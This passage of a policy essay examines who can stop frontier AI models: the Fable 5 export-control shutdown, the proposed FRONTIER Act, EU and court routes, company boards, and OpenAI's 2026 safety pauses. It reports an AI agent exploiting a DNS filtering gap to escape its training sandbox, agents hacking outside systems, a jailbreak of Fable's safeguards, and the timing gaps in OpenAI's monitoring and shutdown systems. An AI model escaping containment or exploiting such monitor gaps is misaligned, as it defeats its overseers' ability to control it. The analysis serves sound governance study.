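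Developers could also spread a training run over many sites. A hundred thousand H100s with their servers need roughly 120 to 150 megawatts, but if they were split evenly over ten sites, each site would need only 12 to 15. Epoch says it may miss data centres below 100 megawatts. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese network that links 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. This is a company blog post, and it does not show that anyone has trained a frontier model this way. Long distances make training harder, but a government that wanted to hide a project might accept the lost efficiency.

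Computation used after training is even harder to interpret. A data center looks much the same from above whether it is training a model, serving customers or running thousands of copies of an internal model that are designing its successor. Regulators may most want to know about that last use, but a developer could switch to it without any new construction. Only records from the developer or its cloud company would show the switch.

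Most of these methods fail for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A user can run a copy on privately owned machines, strip out its safeguards and retrain it, leaving no cloud account to check and no logs at the developer. The chips involved may be too few to show up in satellite images or trigger export rules. However, independent researchers can study the model itself as closely as they like, and the developer cannot cut off their access. If they find something dangerous, releasing a safer version or ordering the file taken down would not affect copies that people had already saved.

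## When may a government stop a model?

An order to stop a model works only while somebody still controls every copy. Claude Fable 5 met that condition in June 2026 because it ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off. Three days after it went on sale, the US Commerce Department issued an order that took it offline worldwide. No American statute sets out when the government may do this, so the case is an example of how officials act without one.

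### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called.

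Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they did not describe. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to get a ban on all users. That seems likely, since they had spent the day asking for such a ban.

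The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department can do this in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

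Using one against an AI model was new. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights, as controlled technology, and for years it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still found the authority plausible, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might be such information. But it is hard to justify a ban on Canadians under a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

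Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on it. The next company to receive such a letter would have to make much the same argument from scratch. The 2018 act also exempts most export decisions from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court.

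### How good was the evidence?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable public models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

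Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council.

The government's case rested as much on Anthropic's conduct as on Amazon's findings. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites sources who say officials had warned the company that Fable would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI. A senior official said Anthropic did not take seriously requests to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company never refused to fix anything and that officials gave it no details. IAPP's *The global implications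 of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who told Politico that the government had used export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable.

Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives another reason for the order. If officials feared that China had gained access to Mythos, that would explain why they restricted it even though Amazon had not bypassed its safeguards. They have published no evidence for this.

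The officials had a fair point about urgency. Anthropic itself had held back the first Mythos model because it was so good at hacking, so a credible report that Fable's safeguards had failed needed a fast answer. The officials were acting on a Friday afternoon and could not spend two weeks comparing models first. If a developer keeps selling a model while it disputes such a report, everyone else bears the risk that the developer is wrong.

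The order itself is much harder to defend. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also argued that recalling models on this basis would stop almost every new launch, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that never fail. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The order also locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. If a small, cheap model could write the same exploit, removing Fable did little to protect anyone from it.

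On 26 June the department partly lifted the order, letting selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

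Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, listed promises by Anthropic to detect security risks and cooperate with the government. The Atlantic Council points out that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers still do not know what would get their models banned or restored.

### The request to OpenAI

With Fable still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch, but it had not expected to start with only about 20 customers or to have the government approve each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6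 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. When the limits ended, a White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

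This went better than the Fable order in most ways. Nobody lost a product they were already using, and the testing came before the launch. But an informal request leaves nothing for a court to review.

### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would replace this improvisation with a procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are behind the bill, which dates from July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, as follows:

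1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
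3. To keep the restriction, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order. This lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can block it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

Four congressional committees would receive each order within three days. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by quickly retraining and renaming the model.

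The bill's trigger is an "imminent" catastrophic risk. It uses the same measure of catastrophic risk as SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage) and defines "imminent" as "present or impending". The risk therefore has to exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could be years away. A secretary could plausibly apply the trigger to any model that gives real help with a biological weapon.

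The timetable is slow for the developer. If the law had applied to Fable and Anthropic had requested a hearing on the day of the order, the secretary would have had until 12 July to rule, but the real order ended on 30 June. Anthropic could also have asked for the order to be rescinded and received an answer by 26 June, though from the same official who had issued it. In the meantime, courts could hear a claim that the emergency power was unconstitutional, but they could not review whether the evidence was sound.

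### A judge, a commission or a lawsuit

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would let the government block a model only after showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The bill requires the same amount of harm as the FRONTIER Act. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and they would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results.

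According to Quartz (2026), the framework Anthropic proposed in June included a fourth danger, AI that speeds up its own development. The October draft does not list this danger as a ground for blocking a model. The omission is odd, because Anthropic's chief executive had just asked for a speed limit on that process.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He is right about speed, since the Fable order took effect within hours and needed no judge. But the government's current power is legally doubtful, and a clear power that needs a judge could be more useful than a fast one that a court might strike down. Anthropic told critics it would rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough".

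The European Union can already halt sales of a model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can require access to a model to evaluate it, and it can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. Developers that refuse can face large fines. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, except in urgent cases.

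The Commission has not yet used this power to pull a frontier model from sale. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after the hacks by their agents during testing. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could do little about a prototype that escapes from a laboratory in California, though it could still remove a finished product from the European market.

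Private groups have also tried to stop models. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A lawsuit has the advantage that it can go ahead even if every official in Washington sides with the companies.

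The lawsuit will probably be hard to win. California's main unfair competition statute requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, although the state's supreme court held in 2023 that staff time an organisation spends responding to the disputed practice can count as such a loss. A chief executive's general warning is also weak evidence that a particular model is dangerous, and even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to stop an industry on that basis.

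| | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 order | Risk of reaching foreign military intelligence; emerging technology vital to security | Commerce secretary | None published | No fixed end; lasted 18 days | Very limited court review |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court |
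| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A court, at the government's request | Government must demonstrate the risk | Depends on the court's order | Higher courts |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the Act, or serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission | "Serious and substantiated" concern for orders to reduce a risk | No fixed limit | EU courts |
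| San Francisco lawsuit | Unfair or unlawful business practice | A judge | More likely than not | Until a court changes the injunction | Higher courts |

### The rest of the FRONTIER Act

Most of the bill is about giving officials enough information to know when to use the emergency power. Its duties grow with the size of the company:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or began to | Report incidents within 72 hours; publish a report with each new model |
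| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register; publish a safety framework; have an annual audit; report quarterly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Under the bill, a large developer could not legally develop or operate a frontier model without registering. This is much weaker than a licence, because the company would only have to identify itself, its main owners and its contacts, and pay a fee. The bill does not let officials refuse a registration because they think a model is unsafe.

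The incident rule goes further than California's SB 53. Stolen weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, so a developer whose agents escaped and hacked another company would probably have to report it.

The licensed verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, not just whether the company follows its own rules. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure either well, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree. Verifiers would get unredacted records and would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would still choose their own verifiers, an arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The Commerce Department could revoke a lax verifier's licence or order another assessment, which should reduce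 the problem but not remove it.

States could no longer impose their own new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting. In return, state attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers for violations. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The sponsors' June draft went further and would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Emergency shutdowns are not on the current list of subjects closed to the states, so California might still be able to create the shutdown power that Governor Newsom has recommended.

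Critics say the new federal office would be weak, and several provisions in the text support them. The commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary for AI security, with no fixed term, to write the rules and license the verifiers. The commerce secretary could issue or lift an emergency order over the under secretary's objection. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though training keeps getting more efficient. Registration fees would cover only the cost of registration, so the office would need money from Congress to hire experts.

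The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and the Senate has not agreed on an alternative. A Senate bill for mandatory reviews of frontier models stalled on 29 September, the day the companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House. Semafor described a draft by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic then put the senators' agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public risk disclosures and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions.

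### Speed and due process

A model that helps somebody attack a power grid could do its damage in an afternoon, so a government needs to be able to act the same day. It could still go through a judge, because federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. Such an order normally expires after 14 days. Assessing a technical claim overnight would be harder for the judge. A written assessment from CAISI or a verifier would help, but somebody would need to have tested the model before the emergency.

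The Atlantic Council would keep the decision with the executive branch but require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", notice to Congress within 48 hours and expiry after 30 days. Those deadlines are sensible, but requiring a finding of ongoing harm is a mistake because officials would have to wait until the harm had begun, which is much too late for a pathogen.

The best compromise is probably a short administrative order followed by court review. The secretary could stop a model for a week on a preliminary finding, and the government would then have to persuade a judge to extend the order. A week would have been enough for CAISI to check whether Haiku could write the same exploit as Fable. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without court review of the evidence are hard to justify when software companies can lose customers for good in less time.

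### Mistakes in both directions

Officials can stop a harmless model or leave a dangerous one running. A rough way to compare the two mistakes is to stop a model only if:

$$p \times e \times H > c \times t$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model would otherwise contribute to a disaster, *H* is the cost of that disaster, *e* is the share of the risk that the order would remove, *c* is the daily cost of the order and *t* is its length in days.

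Suppose a shutdown costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day (an invented figure), so a 45-day order costs $900 million. If the order would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 billion, the minimum in the FRONTIER Act, it is worthwhile only if the disaster is at least 90% likely. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, a probability of 0.9% is enough. No single standard of proof suits both cases, so a law should require less certainty as the possible harm grows. None of the designs in the table above clearly does this.

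The Fable dispute was largely about *e*. Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was, but if attackers could get the same help from a dozen other models, *e* was close to zero and the order could not do more good than harm. The FRONTIER Act handles this awkwardly. It exempts information that people can get elsewhere in a similar form, but only if the other source is not an AI model like Fable. A developer could not use this exemption by arguing, as Anthropic did, that its competitors' models were just as helpful.

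Officials can also reduce *c* with a narrower order. Both the FRONTIER Act and export law allow restrictions on particular users or uses. Blocking security-related requests for two weeks would have dealt with Amazon's discovery and left Fable available to the lawyers at Legion.

### Does the First Amendment limit licensing?

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that the decision must reach a court quickly. If releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing system for models would have to meet similar conditions.

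US courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects an AI model or its output. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring an export licence for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, that a chatbot's output was speech.

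The government has its strongest legal case when it restricts what a hosted model does, such as writing a working attack on a hospital's network. Its case is weaker when it bans publishing model weights, which looks more like banning a book of instructions. Anthropic's draft would probably hold up best against a legal challenge because a court decides first. The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable because its provisional orders could stop a model for over six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

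### Political use

The Fable order applied to a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it in public. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. That may be true, but the government published no test results to check it against. Officials then treated OpenAI's comparable model more gently. They may have learned from the first attempt, but without a published standard, outsiders cannot rule out favouritism.

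The FRONTIER Act would partly guard against this by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction that bypassed the procedure. But a president could avoid the clause by giving a different reason. The Fable letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the technology, and a future letter could do the same without mentioning a catastrophe. Congress would have to limit the export power as well to close this gap.

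The procedure would also leave the decision with a cabinet member whom the president can fire. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might first hear of a 45-day ban from the company. The Atlantic Council's requirement of a written CAISI finding would help with orders longer than a few days, provided that the secretary could not dictate or overrule the finding. An administration could still choose which models to target, but it would need a finding signed by a scientist to keep one offline for longer than that.

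## Who inside a company can say no?

A developer can stop its own model without relying on a statute or a court. Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5 at any time during its three days on sale without proving anything to anyone. Whether a company uses that power depends on who holds it, what they know and who can fire them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its safety framework since April 2025, shows how companies usually make release decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards, then recommends whether to go ahead. The company's leadership appoints the group and can reject its advice, so safety staff can argue against a release but cannot block one that the chief executive wants. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse leadership's decision.

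A company's directors can overrule or replace its chief executive. In most companies, the shareholders elect the directors and can replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic have given much of the power to choose directors to bodies that are supposed to care about more than profit.

### Who chooses the directors?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This duty is hard to enforce from outside because, under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over it. They must hold at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its shares, which is about 24,000 shares at the $83 price of Anthropic's stock offering.

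The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can remove them at any time. It has held this power since a restructuring in October 2025, which left it with only about 26% of the shares. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require more safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own rules would allow. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee had gained the power to delay launches a year before the restructuring. As a condition of the restructuring, Delaware's attorney general also required directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security.

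This is formally the strongest internal check at any frontier developer, but the Foundation and the company had nearly the same directors when the restructuring took effect. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on both boards. Only Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board alone. He can attend the company's board meetings and see its papers, but most of the people he would need to back him in a dispute are also company directors. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who serve only there, though two would still be a small minority.

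Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic says the Trust selects board members and advises the board and leadership. One of its choices is Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Trust cannot order anyone to stop a model. It would have to persuade the directors it picked or replace them, and either would be slow if a launch were only a week away.

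Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its founders a separate source of power. The company has five classes of shares and sold only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public shareholders get one vote per share. Dario Amodei and six other people belong to Founder LLC, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). That majority applies to general shareholder matters, while the Trust elects most of the board.

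*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but also concentrates authority in a small group. The Trust is the main check on that group, but when Anthropic described it in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its rules without the trustees' consent. If that still holds and the founders' share counts in such a vote, the founders could block a change but would need other shareholders' votes to pass one.

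Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no foundation or trust above the board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's. Elon Musk had nearly 80% of SpaceX's votes before it merged with xAI in February 2026. Zuckerberg and Musk are also chief executives, so either could replace a board that refused to release a model. Alphabet's founders no longer run it day to day, but they could overrule its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

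| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The OpenAI Foundation | The Trust appoints most of them, shareholders the rest | Shareholders, with founders holding most of the votes |
| What the overseers must learn | Management briefs the safety committee on tests before major releases | Under the 2023 terms, the Trust gets notice of actions that could significantly alter the business | Directors can ask for company records but mostly rely on management |
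| Who can remove the overseers | The Foundation's board, which also chooses its own members | The Trust can remove the directors it chose | The controlling shareholders |
| Who can stop a release | Management, the board or the safety committee | Management or the board | Management or the board |

Company law allows an ordinary board to refuse a release. American courts rarely second-guess directors who make an informed decision in good faith, and avoiding a catastrophe is an easy business decision to defend. But a controlling shareholder who disagrees can replace the directors.

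### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its greatest power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of OpenAI shares. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

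A law firm's review later concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so it is weak evidence on whether a board can stop a dangerous model. It does show that the directors could use a legal power against the wishes of the staff and the main investor, but only for less than a week. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that the board learned from Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

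### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI's first safety pause followed the Hugging Face breach. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restarted the work one type at a time. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

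Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that threshold, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that the pause had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

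In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had not been monitoring every training run in which a model used tools, and said it now required monitoring for all such runs with its stronger models. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

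That rule may matter more than anything in the table above. Staff no longer have to prove danger before they stop a run, because somebody must quickly show that it is safe to continue. But the announcement did not cover what would happen if an executive told staff to carry on anyway.

### The pause of September 2026

The system was tested in a real incident on 20 September, when an AI agent training in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address lookup system. The agent used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended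 it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If this was one of the highest-priority alerts, the August rule called for a pause roughly two hours earlier.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that work would resume only after the company had validated its fixes and tested them against simulated attacks. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run, although this was expensive and no government had ordered it.

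Despite the August pause and the new network controls, another escape happened a month later. The monitoring worked well, but the process for stopping models worked badly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system the company built to fix that. The system connects all the research work in which models produce output, and it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room breaks down, the output stops too.

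The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop a model. OpenAI's August targets allowed up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after the monitors detected a problem, then another 30 for staff to judge it, so a model could run for an hour before that decision. Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, not every copy of a released product. Experts cited by Stan warn that large models run across many data centres, some of which the developer may not control. Senator John Kennedy's proposed AI Emergency Button Act would leave the shutdown switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September.

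OpenAI has started to ask for reasons to continue as well as ways to stop. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company wanted structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. Its "aspirational north star" was a full safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those nuclear operators write. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safety cases among the company's controls, along with training without live internet access and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. Reviewing staff use separately is an improvement, but OpenAI still decides whether its own safety argument is good enough.

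### Can a company be trusted to stop itself?

The best argument for letting companies control their own AI is that nobody else could have caught the September agent in 12 minutes. A regulator might not have known that the model existed. A company can also act on a suspicion, whereas a government usually needs a legal basis and some evidence. The Fable order showed what can happen when a government has little of either. OpenAI stopped valuable work twice in two months without an order from any public authority.

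But a company that stops also puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that carry on. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about a sixth less for everything else, while a rival that doesn't monitor can still use that sixth. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company's framework explicitly allows for this pressure. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and to remain more protective than the rival. This limits the damage, but its standard still depends partly on the behaviour of the least careful developer. Anthropic made a comparable retreat in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models.

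In August the two companies reached opposite conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. It pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. METR later agreed that the risk was low but found the evidence about misalignment far from adequate. Anthropic may have been right not to pause, but the people who made that judgement also had a competitor to beat. (It has since adopted a short wait before using a new model to build the next one.)

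A joint pause would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone. Altman raised the idea at a staff meeting in September, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that getting rivals to agree might be difficult. A joint pause may also be legally risky, because TechSpot links the companies' public support for slowing down to a new antitrust lawsuit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI now wants shared thresholds at which every developer must show that its safeguards work, and argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks for government interventions that "shift incentives". OpenAI has already held itself back twice, so its requests for outside help are decent evidence that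 its internal controls are not enough.

Revenue also pushes companies toward release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards for release. By 11 September Astra was on sale, and demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The safeguards may well have justified the launch, but the company's most serious warning about a model delayed its release by weeks at most.

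Anthropic's board would face a similar problem. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing listed $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, a little over a quarter of what the leases require. It needs to sell a lot of Claude to pay the rest. Several of its suppliers also bought shares, so some of its new owners earn money when it uses more chips. Alphabet has an advertising business, so it could probably afford to cancel a model more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, even though its formal safety structure is weaker.

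Directors also need to know about a decision before they can refuse it. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI executives reportedly pressed for faster testing despite staff concerns, and a committee briefed only by those executives might never have heard about the concerns. Delaware law gives directors some reason to ask. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. The ruling encourages boards to set up a reporting channel, but it does not guarantee that bad news will reach them.

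### How would anyone know that a board can refuse?

No frontier developer has publicly described a case in which its board blocked a release that management wanted. OpenAI's pauses concerned research and training rather than releases, and the August announcement did not mention the board or its safety committee, so management may have made the decision alone.

Convincing evidence that a board can say no would be a dated record of management asking to launch a model, the board refusing despite an estimate of the lost revenue, and the launch waiting until the company met the board's conditions. The evidence would be stronger if the directors who refused were still on the board a year later. An outside auditor could confirm all this without publishing the model's secrets. The auditor should also check whether the directors had heard directly from the testers, and whether they had ever asked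 for a test that management had not offered.

Outsiders could also learn something from a long run of approvals, but less from a short one. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound committee would refuse one release in ten. It would still approve ten in a row about 35% of the time, so ten approvals are only weak evidence that a committee approves whatever it is given. It would approve thirty in a row only about 4% of the time. But a good committee might seldom need to refuse, because managers learn not to bring it bad proposals, so companies should also count the releases that their boards delayed or changed. The board committees promised under the White House accord could publish those figures every year from 2027.

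## Should final control lie with companies, governments or the public?

A company's board can refuse a release, but it answers to the founders or to a foundation that picks its own members. The people who would be affected by a bad decision did not choose the board, the founders or the foundation. Proposals for changing this vary widely and include private inspectors licensed by the state, public rules for private companies, a government-led project, and models that anyone can download.

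### Private inspectors

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped to write the White House's AI Action Plan, doubts that a single regulator could keep up with AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a market for regulation that works like this:

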